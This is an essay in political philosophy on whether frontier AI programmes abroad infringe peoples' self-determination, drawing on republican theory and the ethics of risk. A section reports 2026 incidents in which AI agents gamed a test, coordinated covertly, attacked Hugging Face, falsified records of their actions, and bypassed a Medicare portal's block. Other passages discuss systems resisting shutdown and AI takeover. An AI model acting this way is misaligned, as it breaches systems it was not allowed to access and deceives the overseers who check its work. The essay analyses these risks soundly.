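| Stays contained | Not infringed | Not infringed, unless containment depends only on the owner's goodwill |
| Gives its owner overwhelming power, with a promise not to use it | Not infringed before use or threat | Infringed once the owner knows it has the power |
| May escape control | Not infringed before an escape; disputed afterwards | Arguably infringed by the developer state's unchecked choice of risk |

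### Simpson: someone could always dominate

The philosopher Thomas Simpson argues that nobody can have republican freedom, because other people could always join forces against them. Simpson imagines three masters and a slave. No master is strong enough to interfere with the slave alone, but any two can do it together. If one master is ready to attack and the other two refuse, Simpson thinks the slave plainly depends on the two who refuse. He then makes all three masters benevolent. The slave is safer, but he would still be wise to keep his masters happy, and only their kindness protects him. If good intentions do not make the slave of a single master free, they should not make this slave free either.

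The same is true of anyone who lives among other people, since enough of them could always combine against one person. Simpson argues that Pettit cannot easily deny that groups have such power, because Pettit's own theory relies on it. In that theory, citizens avoid domination by the state because together they can resist it and, in the last resort, overthrow it. But if they have that power, they can also crush any individual among them, and if they lack it, the state dominates them all.

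States are in the same position. Any fifty countries could together ruin another, and this was true long before AI. If that already amounts to domination, the owner of an overwhelming AI system is just one more dominator among many. The non-domination reading then no longer explains what is wrong with the owner's programme.

Pettit replies, drawing on work with Frank Lovett, that a group which might form creates only the possibility that someone will dominate. It actually dominates once its members know that the others would back them. In his example, the hostile racists who fill a café dominate a newcomer before anyone speaks, because each knows that the rest would join in if he told the newcomer to get out. A crowd of strangers who could do the same but have no such understanding does not dominate the newcomer. Simpson had already called this sort of distinction unmotivated, arguing that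 interference by a group is at least as worrying as interference by one person. He has a point about the worry, but Pettit can agree that people should fear a likely coalition and still hold that nobody is under its power until it exists.

Whichever side of that argument is right, the overwhelming programme is a clear case of domination. Simpson discusses a test, devised by the American philosopher Niko Kolodny, for whether one agent is under another's power. The first agent is under the second's power if the second would succeed in an attack it decided to make while everybody else's intentions stayed the same. A country that would need forty-nine allies does not have this power under Kolodny's test, and Simpson adds a further test to catch such coalitions. A government that could switch off another country's power grid by itself does have it under the original test, much like the single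 master with whom the discussion began.

Simpson's conclusion is more useful to the developer state than his objection. He defends an older republican view in which freedom depends partly on the virtue of one's fellow citizens. A developer state might say that other peoples can likewise rely on its decency. However, Simpson notes that if self-restraint by the powerful were enough for freedom, a kind master's slave would count as free. Relying on virtue is also easier to accept among citizens who are roughly equal and must rely on one another. Tuvaluans would depend on American virtue far more than Americans would depend on theirs.

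Moen (2023), in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, reaches a milder verdict than Simpson. He thinks republican freedom might be possible, but its requirement of protection is too vague for us to be sure. This vagueness is a practical problem for an affected people, which would have to say how strong a check on a foreign AI programme must be. Pettit's test of looking others in the eye is a rough guide to this between neighbours, and it is much rougher between governments.

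### Kolodny: what the idea adds

Kolodny's *The Pecking Order* (2023) raises more basic doubts. In a passage that Pettit quotes, Kolodny says republicans object to a person's power merely because "there is some counterfactual world" in which that person behaves badly. He thinks slavery and caste are instead wrong because they rank one person below another, a relation he calls subordination. In his view, subordination can exist only between individual human beings who deal with one another, and it is a kind of category mistake to think of an individual as ranked below a collective such as a state.

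If Kolodny is right, most of an affected people's complaint disappears. Kenyans and the American government do not stand in a hierarchy in his sense, and few Kenyans will ever deal with the engineers whose work endangers them. They could still object to the danger, but then the danger explains what is wrong, and domination adds nothing. According to Pettit, Kolodny also suspects that interference amounts to either invading someone's body or property or leaving them with worse choices than they are entitled to. The argument would then need to establish what affected peoples are entitled to, which it could not do just by appealing to domination.

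Pettit answers that power over someone is a fact about the actual world. Even a kind master has the slave at his mercy today, and describing this doesn't require reference to other possible worlds. The slave still has a complaint when an attack is very unlikely, because the master's power gives him a reason to worry in addition to the probability of an attack.

The overwhelming programme separates these two reasons. Its owner could be a stable democracy with an excellent record, so that the chance of abuse is tiny. If other peoples would still have a serious complaint, the idea of domination explains something that the idea of risk does not. Many readers will think they would, especially if they imagine another state controlling the system. Someone who sees no serious complaint in this case should probably side with Kolodny and treat the whole matter as one of risk.

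One version of republicanism is less vulnerable to Kolodny's objections. *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination* (Icardi, 2025) draws on the philosopher Dorothea Gädeke, who holds that an ability to interfere is domination only if it rests on a robust, structural asymmetry of power. A passer-by does not dominate someone merely by being able to push them into the road. Icardi thinks that several of Kolodny's objections lose their force against this account. According to Kolodny's *Replies*, she also claims that it identifies an objectionable kind of asymmetry that his own account cannot. The relation between a developer state and most other countries could well be structurally asymmetric in Gädeke's sense, because an advantage in chips, capital and trained engineers does not come and go with a single government's policy, and the countries without it cannot acquire it by passing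 a law.

On the non-domination reading, the symmetry argument is therefore strongest against a programme that would give one state overwhelming power, and in that case it does not depend on the chance of an accident. Against an unsafe programme, it needs the further claim that other peoples are wronged when a foreign state alone decides how much danger they face. In both cases the natural remedy is a check that the developer state does not control. Such a check might let the programme continue, because domination ends once the state can no longer treat other peoples as it likes.

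Americans can use the same reasoning. A foreign government that could stop their AI programme whenever it wished, without having to give reasons, would dominate them, so any check on the programme cannot be left to another state's sole discretion. A developer state that rejects non-domination because it dislikes the limits on its own programme also gives up this protection. It could still object to actual interference, but not to a rival that had gained overwhelming power and promised not to use it.

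## How an AI programme abroad could end or remake a society

Complaints about interference and about domination both assume that AI built in one country can deeply affect another. Researchers describe three ways this could happen. An AI system, or a person using one, could cause a catastrophe that spreads across borders. A government whose AI is far better than anyone else's could gain the power to overrule other governments. Or AI could enter a society through trade and everyday use until the people there no longer make the important decisions about their society.

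### Catastrophe

Loss of control could begin with an ordinary failure of training. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) describes a common method in which people rate a system's answers and the system learns to give answers that they rate highly. The raters sometimes mistakenly approve bad behaviour, and the system can then learn goals that nobody intended. A very capable system with such a goal would have reason to gather resources and stop anyone switching it off, because both would help it reach almost any goal. In the worst case it would disable or kill the people who could interfere with it, most of whom would live outside the country that built it.

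Misuse doesn't require a failure of this kind. An obedient system could help a terrorist group make a biological weapon, and the resulting epidemic would spread to countries that had never allowed the system in.

Extinction would end a people's self-determination for good. Short of that, societies have recovered from terrible destruction, as Japan did after 1945 and Rwanda after 1994. But the war was over when Japan began to rebuild, whereas an escaped AI system might still be running and might work against the recovery. An affected people could prepare its hospitals and protect its power grid, but it could do little by itself to prevent a catastrophe caused by an AI programme abroad.

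*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that competition between developer states makes the danger worse. Supporters of a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks, assume that it would defeat any army. Katzke and Futerman reply that, if so, a state that lost control of it would be in mortal danger too. They also think that only extremely fast progress could produce so large an advantage, and that control is hardest when progress is fast. A race would then push each side to build the system before anyone knew how to control it. Most peoples other than Americans and Chinese would bear this risk with no prospect of gaining the advantage.

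### The Hugging Face and Medicare breaches

Two incidents in 2026 give some evidence about the early steps of such a catastrophe. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit known software flaws, and on 8 July it started experiments with tens of thousands of AI agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. Some of the tasks turned out to be impossible, and the agents assigned to them began looking for ways to cheat.

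Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research report their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents found one another on an unauthorised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July, although they acknowledged in their written reasoning that it was outside their tasks. They seem mainly to have been looking for information about how the automatic scorer worked.

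Agents also researched how to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained some falsification, all of it on a small scale. Many agents stopped early on 12 July, and METR does not know why. The investigators warn that their data left out a small fraction of the activity, and that they had to use often unreliable AI tools for much of the analysis.

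The Australian breach happened earlier, on 18 June. An OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines requested figures from a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. When the portal blocked part of the request, the agent bypassed the block. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no evidence of access to patient records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor".

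OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, 84 days after the breach happened. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, the company sent its notice to a public mailbox that researchers normally use to report security flaws. The government's systems had not detected the intrusion.

Australians have suffered much worse breaches by human hackers, none of which threatened Australian self-government. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) lists earlier breaches, including those of the insurer Medibank in 2022, which exposed the data of about 9.7 million people, and the prescription service MediSecure in 2024, which exposed the data of 12.9 million.

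The two incidents show that agents can get past barriers without anybody wanting them to. In one case, they did so across a national border while on a harmless errand. At Hugging Face, they also cooperated in large numbers. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers don't expect better security controls to solve the problem on their own. The agents in these incidents, however, were trying to pass a test and to find a statistic. To end a society, an escaped system would have to keep running while governments tried to stop it, and take over or destroy services that people cannot live without.

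### A state that can overrule the others

AI could also threaten other peoples while doing exactly what its owner wants. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider what would happen if the United States gained a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning it could get its way in every area of power indefinitely. They call it "trampling" when a country uses such an advantage to undermine another country's survival. The means could include new weapons, devastating cyberattacks and extremely skilful influence operations.

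Patell and Guest doubt that an advantage of this size is possible. The United States would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a tolerable level, which would be very difficult against a nuclear power. Katzke and Futerman add that the advance would have to be sudden, since rivals could keep up with a gradual one.

These doubts should reassure China more than Kenya. Kenya has no nuclear weapons, so a much smaller lead would be enough to overrule it. The United States could defeat Kenya's army today, but Americans would die in an occupation and the government would lose votes. Abungu and colleagues expect autonomous weapons to weaken that restraint, because a government that sends machines to war loses fewer soldiers. AI could therefore remove a practical protection for weaker countries long before it gave anyone an advantage over China.

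A dominated people might survive, and even keep its parliament, but a foreign power would make the important decisions for it. Empires have fallen, and Patell and Guest note that rivals might expect an American lead to be temporary. But if the lead lasted, nobody outside the United States could end it. A people could avoid domination only if it had comparable AI or a very strong ally.

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince others that it would not trample them even if it could, a strategy they call restraint. One obstacle is that a penalty that looks large today might mean little to a country that AI had made vastly richer and stronger. Another is that a government may mean its promise but lose the next election, or change its mind once it has the power.

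They set out the first obstacle in a simple game. An aggressive government would gain V by dominating its rival and suffer a penalty m for breaking its promise. It keeps the promise only if m is at least as large as V. In ordinary diplomacy the penalty is mostly a damaged reputation, which a dominant state might hardly notice. Spending money in advance to show good faith doesn't help. The money is gone whether or not the government attacks later, so an aggressive government would spend it too and wait.

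Their nearer-term proposals try to raise the cost of breaking the promise, or to make it harder to break:

- Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave.
- The president could appoint officials with a record of restraint, and Congress could oversee secret weapons programmes more closely.
- Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike.

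Patell and Guest think that each measure would be too weak alone but that several together might reassure a rival that was already unsure of American intentions. The wording of any new law would matter. A 2014 war powers bill, which Congress did not pass, covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. A first strike by AI-derived weapons might not involve service members or last that long.

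Their more speculative proposals are stronger. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. It could build weapons that fire only in response to an attack, or a mechanism that disables important American assets after an American first strike. For all of these, other governments would need a way to check that the United States had not secretly built replacements. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such limits today.

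These proposals address American policymakers and aim to make a preventive war against the United States less likely. That aim gives Washington a reason to reassure China but much less reason to reassure Tuvalu, which could not start such a war. Some of the measures would protect Tuvalu anyway, since an AI system that refused to help undermine any country's sovereignty would protect weak countries as well as powerful ones. But sovereignty belongs to states, so the same refusal might do nothing for the Sámi, who have no state of their own. Most of the nearer-term measures also leave the United States in control of the check, so a later Congress or president could remove it.

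### Change that moves decisions elsewhere

A people can lose control of its future without an accident or an attack. Abungu and colleagues define highly capable AI as systems at least as good as people at economically valuable tasks, and describe six ways it could harm the countries of the Global South. One is the catastrophe from badly trained systems described above. The others are economic decline, deadlier armed conflict, more durable authoritarian rule, manipulation, and the subordination of local cultures.

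The economic argument is the most straightforward. Many poorer countries have grown by selling cheap labour to richer ones, first in factories and later in services such as telemarketing and computer support. If AI can do that work, foreign companies can automate it and bring it home, and most of the profits will go to the countries that own the AI. Workers could lose their jobs without ever having used AI. Even if the Philippines banned it entirely, a bank in Chicago could still use it to replace its call centre in Manila.

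In armed conflict and under authoritarian rule, the people's own government or a local armed group does much of the harm. Abungu and colleagues expect foreign powers to supply AI weapons to warring factions, as several states have reportedly supplied drones and other arms in Sudan. They also fear that a dictator could use AI agents to watch dissidents continuously, and AI weapons that would fire on a crowd whenever ordered to. A people in this position would lose internal self-determination, its say over its own government, to a dictator whom the developer state had enabled.

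The arguments about manipulation and culture are harder to assess. Surveys have found more trust in AI in Brazil, India and South Africa than in richer countries, which Abungu and colleagues take as a sign that people there would be easier to manipulate. They also point out that AI models learn from internet text, in which some societies appear far more than others, and from the judgements of human raters. Researchers compared the cultural values of two older OpenAI models, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They found that the later model gave far more secular answers, and attributed the change to training on human ratings. Abungu and colleagues doubt that retraining a model on local material would change its basic outlook much. They may be right, but a comparison of two models cannot establish this, and the finding suggests that training can change a model's values substantially.

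Abungu and colleagues are more convincing when they argue that a government could do little alone. People can use a virtual private network to get round a block on a foreign AI service. Regulators in poorer countries have few experts and little money. In December 2024, Abungu and colleagues knew of no regulator in the Global South that had investigated the use of AI in its own society. They therefore recommend that these countries form coalitions and try to influence AI companies and Western governments while the systems are still under development.

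*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains how changes like these could become permanent. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions have always needed people to run them. Governments have needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gave them reasons to build schools and extend political rights. If AI did most of the work, a government could fund itself by taxing AI profits and would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that gained from the change could use their wealth to influence the law, and firms that held back from using AI would lose business to competitors that used it.

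An affected people might be even worse off. If most AI profits arose abroad, its government would lose tax revenue from its workers without gaining new revenue.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet their basic needs in an economy that no longer depends on them. In relative disempowerment, they may live well but have less and less influence. The researchers compare this to the position of Indigenous peoples in North America, many of whom produce more elaborate art and share it more widely than before, but whose cultures remain marginal within modern states. The comparison is apt for self-determination because a people's culture can flourish while others decide most of what happens around it.

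The process would also disempower Americans, so it would not be one people ruling another. But Americans could vote for politicians who promised to slow it down in the country where companies were building the systems.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument is most open to challenge where it calls the loss "effectively irreversible". Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that they describe only feedback that makes matters worse. People interpret what is happening to them and organise against it, so the process could stop, change direction or reverse. Kulveit and colleagues can partly answer that strikes and boycotts work because companies need workers and customers, and AI would reduce that need. Jedlička can reply that people would act while companies still needed them.

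His reply is stronger for some peoples than for others, because a strike at an American data centre could delay an AI programme, while one in Nairobi probably could not. Jedlička also expects resistance to bring serious social conflict, perhaps before the most advanced AI arrives. Even without conflict, a gradual decline can end suddenly. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a pathway in which many smaller disruptions weaken a society until one event triggers a catastrophe.

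### Where influence becomes loss

Foreign films, trade and interest rates reshape societies too. Abungu and colleagues themselves cite the sociologist Clara Rodríguez, who shows how American television spread American views of social relationships around the world. A critic may ask why AI should infringe self-determination when these other influences do not.

A threshold with four conditions could answer this. The change must be severe, reaching a society's main institutions or the way most of its members live. It must be irreversible. It must be unavoidable, meaning that the people could not have kept it out without intolerable hardship. And it must take away the people's capacity to decide their political status and development. Television and interest rates do not meet the last condition, because the countries they affect still govern themselves.

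Colonial rule is a harder test, because any sensible threshold has to include it. It was severe, most of the peoples subjected to it could not prevent it, and it took away their capacity to decide. But it was reversible, since dozens of colonies became independent within twenty years of 1945. A threshold that required permanent loss would therefore exclude British colonial rule. The condition should instead be that a people cannot undo the change through its own institutions. Indians could not vote the British out, whereas Mexicans can elect a government that will raise tariffs. Permanence still makes a loss worse, which matters when weighing one people's loss against another's.

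A government may be able to keep a technology out when a people under its rule cannot, as the spread of the internet in Myanmar shows. Abungu and colleagues report that fewer than 1 per cent of people there had access in 2011 and about 44 per cent in 2020. The internet brought information and new ways to earn a living, but people also used online platforms to spread hatred that worsened ethnic violence. In 2017 the army, rather than the internet, drove hundreds of thousands of Rohingya, a Muslim minority, from the country. The Rohingya had no power to restrict the internet, while the generals who seized power in 2021 repeatedly shut it down.

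The threshold also excludes some terrible events. If an epidemic caused by misused AI killed a million Kenyans, Kenya would probably still have a parliament and its people would go on governing themselves. The deaths would gravely wrong the victims without violating Kenyans' self-determination.

| Change from abroad | Severe? | Could the people keep it out? | Could it undo the change itself? | Capacity to decide |
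|---|---|---|---|---|
| American television | Seldom | Largely | Largely | Kept |
| Higher American interest rates | Sometimes | No | Partly, through its own policies | Kept |
| Colonial rule | Yes | Usually not | No | Lost |
| Medicare breach | No | It failed to | Yes | Kept |
| Escaped AI that destroys a state's institutions | Yes | No | Doubtful | Lost |
| Trampling | Yes | Only with comparable AI or a strong ally | No | Lost |
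| Gradual disempowerment | Yes | Perhaps, at a high price | Disputed | Lost by degrees |

Gradual disempowerment is hard to classify as imposed from abroad because people would choose many of the steps themselves. A hospital might buy a system that diagnoses patients, and a ministry might let one draft its budget. If a country could stop at any point and still live reasonably well, the change would resemble the spread of television. If refusing AI left the country unable to earn enough abroad to feed itself, it would have no real choice. The human rights covenants of 1966 support this distinction, since they forbid depriving a people of its means of subsistence.

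Responsibility would also be hard to assign to any one country's programme. Companies in several countries would sell the systems, and customers everywhere would buy them, so the change might continue even if the United States stopped building frontier AI. An affected people would have a weaker complaint against the United States than if an American system had escaped or the American government had trampled the people's rights, even if they had no more control over their future than in those cases.

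## Whether a risk alone can violate the right

Suppose the developer state finishes its programme and nothing goes wrong. Fifty years later, Kenyans still elect their parliament, and a defender of the programme says it infringed nobody's right because nobody lost anything. If so, the symmetry argument applies only to programmes that end in disaster, and nobody would survive the worst disasters to make it.

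### Driving and Russian roulette

Philosophers have mostly discussed this problem for individuals. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked how small the chance of a harm must be before someone can impose that risk without violating the right against the harm. The two simplest answers both fail. A right against every risk would forbid driving through a town, because driving slightly raises the residents' chance of dying. But if people had a right only against harm, a man could play Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger without infringing her rights, as long as the chamber was empty.

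In "Imposing Risks" (1986), Judith Jarvis Thomson describes a woman who turns on her stove and accidentally causes her neighbour's death. According to Zimmerman's *Risk, Rights, and Restitution* (2006), Thomson held that the woman was permitted to turn on the stove but ought not to have caused the death. If the same is true of frontier AI, a state could permissibly start a programme and do wrong only if the programme went badly. Affected peoples would then have a complaint only when it was too late to help them. Zimmerman thinks Thomson's two judgements cannot both be true. He argues that because the woman was permitted to turn on the stove, it is false that she ought not to have caused the death.

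The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson gives a better reason to judge a gamble before its result is known. In his *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), an engineer lets a very heavy transport cross a bridge without reinforcing it, although this leaves a 50 per cent chance that the bridge will collapse. The transport gets across safely. If only the result mattered, she would have acted rightly, and nobody could have told her beforehand what the right decision was. Most people would say she acted badly and was lucky. By the same reasoning, a safe outcome would not show that the AI programme had been permissible.

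One compromise is to recognise a right only against high risks. Nozick saw that this is awkward for people who believe in strict rights. They hold that stealing even a penny violates the owner's right, so they have no obvious basis for ignoring small probabilities of harm if they don't ignore small harms.

McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, raises another objection to the view that a risk infringes a right only above some threshold. Smith can dump a poisonous chemical in a pond, which exposes one neighbour to a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, or in a river, which exposes a million people to a 1 in a million risk each. If the threshold lies between those two risks, using the pond infringes a right and using the river does not, even though the expected number of deaths is 1 for the river and only 0.00001 for the pond. Smith could therefore avoid infringing anyone's rights by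 spreading the danger over more people. This matters for AI because a catastrophe could reach everyone.

Difficulties like these led some philosophers to give up on using rights to decide which risks are permissible. In *Rights and Risk* (1986), McKerlie describes the problem as using rights to draw a principled line between permissible and impermissible dangers. McCarthy reports that McKerlie concluded no adequate theory of rights can draw this line.

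### A right that can be outweighed

McCarthy thinks people have a right against all risks of harm, but that sufficient benefits can outweigh it. For example, if you are on holiday and I need a little of a drug you own to save my life, I may take it, but I will owe you compensation. I may not take it for fun, or if you need it to survive.

To apply this to risks, McCarthy multiplies the size of a harm by its probability. A 10 per cent chance of a ten-unit harm burdens someone as much as a certain one-unit harm. A drive in the country needs only a small benefit to justify it, because it hardly endangers anyone. Exposing someone to high levels of radiation is so dangerous that, in normal circumstances, no benefit would justify it without their consent.

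On this theory, the programme did infringe other peoples' rights even though the gamble succeeded. However, a neighbour's gas stove also infringes rights, so the infringement proves very little until someone weighs the benefits. McCarthy accepts this consequence and suspects that we take risks too lightly, including very small risks to very many people.

The builders' intentions may matter too. Most people would let McCarthy drive for pleasure past Jones's house, at a one in a million risk to Jones's life. Many would forbid him to play Russian roulette on Jones with a million-chamber gun, even if the risk and the pleasure were the same. McCarthy explains that a bad outcome can be harder to justify when someone intends it than when they merely foresee it. The engineers who build frontier AI resemble the driver, so their state still needs some justification, but less than a state that deliberately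 threatened Kenya would.

McCarthy's theory becomes harder to use when the right belongs to a people, because nobody has a way to measure the loss of self-government. Kenyans and Americans might value self-government very differently, and Kenyans might also disagree among themselves.

His view of consent, by contrast, becomes more demanding. He says that someone about to impose even a justified risk should first seek consent, though not necessarily obtain it, unless asking would be too burdensome. Asking individuals often is too burdensome, because the people at risk may be unknown or number in the millions. A developer state could not ask eight billion individuals, but it could ask the 193 member governments of the United Nations, whose representatives already meet in New York. It would have to approach peoples without a state, such as the Sámi, separately. This duty is close to the right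 to be heard that Klabbers finds in the law.

Compensation is a further difficulty. McCarthy connects infringing a right with a duty to compensate its holder, but an AI system that killed everyone would leave nobody to compensate. If the developer state owed affected peoples anything for the risk, it would have to provide it in advance.

### Risk as the loss of a safe option

The legal philosopher John Oberdiek argues in *The Moral Significance of Risking* (2012) that a risk can wrong a person by damaging their autonomy, even if no physical harm follows. This explains the wrong without adding up harms. He compares imposing a risk to laying a trap, which takes away walkers' option of stepping safely on that spot, whether or not they ever go near it or know about the trap. He accepts that some risks are too remote to matter, since a trap in a distant forest takes nothing from someone who spends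 their life in a city. He also develops this account in "Towards a Right Against Risking" (2009) and his book *Imposing Risk* (2017).

A risk alone may violate the right to self-determination, which is partly a right to choose among possible futures. AI agents that can break into government computers make it less safe for Kenya to put its elections or hospital records online, so Kenya has worse options even if no agent ever attacks it.

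Extinction risk fits the theory less well. Kenneth Simons, who reviewed Oberdiek's book for the legal website Jotwell in 2018, imagines a surgeon who accidentally leaves a sponge inside a patient. The sponge could cause fatal bleeding at any time, and nothing the patient does will change the risk. The surgeon has clearly wronged him, but not by making some of his choices less safe than others. A foreign AI programme that might kill everyone is similar, because Kenyans would be in the same danger whether they spent their money on schools or on railways. They have lost security, and Simons suspects that this loss is the real complaint in many of Oberdiek's cases.

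A Jotwell reviewer had earlier raised a related doubt about the 2012 article. The reviewer did not think Oberdiek had shown how a risk reduces the victim's autonomy if it never causes harm and the victim never notices it.

Affected peoples have noticed the risk from AI, though, and their governments may spend money to protect against it. A country that disconnects its power grid from the internet or builds up emergency food stocks has changed its plans because of a programme abroad. Simons counts it as a material harm when people's lives are disrupted by trying to avoid a risk. That harm remains even if the feared disaster never happens, so the claim that nobody lost anything may be false even on a narrow view of loss. But some precautions are a much smaller burden than the loss of self-government, and they support a smaller complaint.

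### A fair exchange of risks

In 2003 Hansson proposed that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but that other considerations can override it. For the right to be overridden, the exposure has to be part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. Driving can meet this condition, because drivers endanger one another but all get to work faster than they would on foot.

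Hansson's condition is stricter than a comparison of total benefits and total risks. He describes a polluting factory in Sweden whose economic benefits to the whole country exceed its health risks. Its neighbours bear all of those risks but receive only a small part of the benefits. The factory is acceptable if only the totals count, but Hansson's principle requires that the arrangement also be good for the neighbours.

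But he doesn't give everyone a veto. If people could forbid any risk they had not agreed to, your neighbours could stop you driving or heating your house with coal. A people that claimed a veto over every foreign risk would have to grant its neighbours a veto over its own chemical plants and dams.

Hansson's condition applies to peoples more easily than McCarthy's or Oberdiek's ideas do, and the developer state will find it hard to meet. Americans and Tuvaluans do not exchange similar dangers, because Tuvalu operates nothing that could end American society. Munthe (1997) makes the same complaint on a smaller scale, about extra risks that Sweden and Denmark chose to run in the Baltic region. Swedes and Danes are responsible for the risk they face, but the citizens of the other Baltic Sea states never asked for it and have no choice about it. Munthe had argued earlier that local protests against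 new technology are rational and lead to better decisions.

Oberdiek has a reply to people who get nothing from a particular risk. For example, cars endanger Amish farmers, who reject modern transport. As Simons explains it, Oberdiek would consider all activities with a similar balance of risks and benefits. The Amish benefit from some of those, so they cannot reasonably reject them all. This reply doesn't help a developer state much. Most peoples take part in many activities that might kill a few strangers, but very few take part in anything that might end other societies. Nuclear-armed states may be an exception.

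A developer state could still argue that AI will benefit everyone, but someone has to decide what counts as a benefit. This is often fairly obvious for an individual whose life is in danger. A people's right to self-determination, however, includes choosing its own form of development. An exchange of risk for benefit would be fair between peoples only if the affected people had some say in its terms.

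### Expected deaths and lost self-determination

If a state with 5 per cent of the world's 8.2 billion people runs a programme that has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, the expected deaths (possible deaths multiplied by their probability) are 82 million. About 78 million of them are abroad.

| Chance of killing everyone | Risk to each person | Expected deaths at home | Expected deaths abroad | Total |
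|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 | 41,000 | 779,000 | 820,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 100 | 4.1 million | 77.9 million | 82 million |
| 10% | 1 in 10 | 41 million | 779 million | 820 million |

A 10 per cent risk of death for each person is not far below the risk in Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver. On McCarthy's theory, it is hard to think of a benefit that would justify imposing this without consent. A large benefit might be enough to justify a risk of 0.01 per cent (1 in 10,000), although that is still high by the usual standards. Hansson reports that most proposed limits below which a lethal risk could be ignored are 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million, and that it is hard to find one above 1 in 10,000. Those limits are also meant for risks that kill a few members of a population, whereas this programme risks killing everyone at once.

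Whatever the probability, 95 per cent of the expected deaths are abroad, so a safer programme reduces the number of expected deaths among other peoples but not their share of the total. The developer state's citizens are in danger too, and their representatives may have accepted that danger on their behalf. This doesn't justify endangering anyone else, just as a drunk driver isn't excused for endangering others because he was also in the car.

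The figure of 82 million is an expected value, since the programme would kill either nobody or 8.2 billion people. Hansson explains that expected deaths are a good guide to rules about seat belts because a country has so many road accidents that luck evens out over the years. Luck cannot even out for a catastrophe that ends humanity, which can happen only once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* adds that calculations of expected value may give implausible weight to tiny chances of extinction. A programme with a 1 in 8 billion chance of killing everyone has about one expected death, but few people would treat it like a programme that is certain to kill one person.

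Expected deaths are an even worse measure of lost self-determination. An epidemic certain to kill 82 million people around the world would have the same expected deaths as the 1 per cent programme, but almost every people would go on governing itself. Conversely, a state could use AI to overrule every other government, and so end every other people's independence, without killing anyone.

Counting expected deaths also gives small peoples too little weight. With a 1 per cent chance of extinction, Tuvalu's roughly ten thousand inhabitants account for about 100 of the 82 million expected deaths, so leaving them out would barely change the total. But in an extinction Tuvaluans would lose their whole future as a people, and their right to self-determination is equal to any other people's.

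Counting expected losses of peoples instead would not solve the problem. A 1 per cent chance of ending all 193 member states of the United Nations comes to about two expected losses, though the programme would end either all of them or none. The count also leaves out stateless peoples, of whom there is no agreed list.

### What experts estimate

The probabilities in the example are invented. For real estimates, researchers have had to rely on surveys and forecasting tournaments. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports an October 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. When the question specified human inability to control advanced AI as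 the cause, the median was 10 per cent. The higher figure is odd, since failure to control AI is only one way AI could cause such an outcome. It suggests that many respondents did not have a settled probability in mind.

The Forecasting Research Institute obtained lower figures in a tournament it ran between June and October 2022 for 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records on earlier forecasting questions. The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. In a project published in 2024, the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. After weeks of discussion, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent.

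These numbers are not directly comparable. Tournament participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100, while Grace and colleagues included permanent disempowerment, which is closer to what an affected people fears. All of the estimates also concern AI in general, so they cannot be used in the worked example as the risk from one state's programme. They predate the most capable current systems and the Hugging Face attack. Superforecasters have good records mostly on questions that resolve within a year or two, and AI researchers may know a great deal about their systems without being good at forecasting. The surveys do show that informed people could defend a figure of 1 per cent, but they could also defend one ten times higher or lower.

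### Who has to prove what

People may disagree about the probability because they disagree about what to compare AI with. Simons describes this as the reference class problem. A man's estimated chance of dying in a car crash might differ depending on whether we class him as an American male or as a regular smoker. Few earlier technologies ended a society, but many arrivals of a much more powerful group among weaker ones did, so an estimate for frontier AI may depend on which comparison someone uses.

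Oberdiek answers that whoever imposes a risk must use its "gravest characterization", as Jotwell quotes him. A mining company in West Virginia should consider the danger to miners rather than the lower average danger to everyone in coal country. Simons asks how far this goes, since careless miners are in even more danger. Taken literally, the rule would let the most pessimistic forecaster decide whether frontier AI is permissible. A more modest version would forbid a developer state from choosing whichever comparison makes its programme look safest.

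Oberdiek also holds that people must take reasonable care to investigate before they act. This duty is more useful to an affected people, because they can complain about a failure to investigate without knowing the probability of harm. If a developer state cut its safety tests short, or refused to let outsiders examine the results, Kenyans would have a complaint whether the true risk was 0.1 per cent or 10 per cent. Their complaint would be about how the state treated the danger to them, and it would not show that the programme had to stop.

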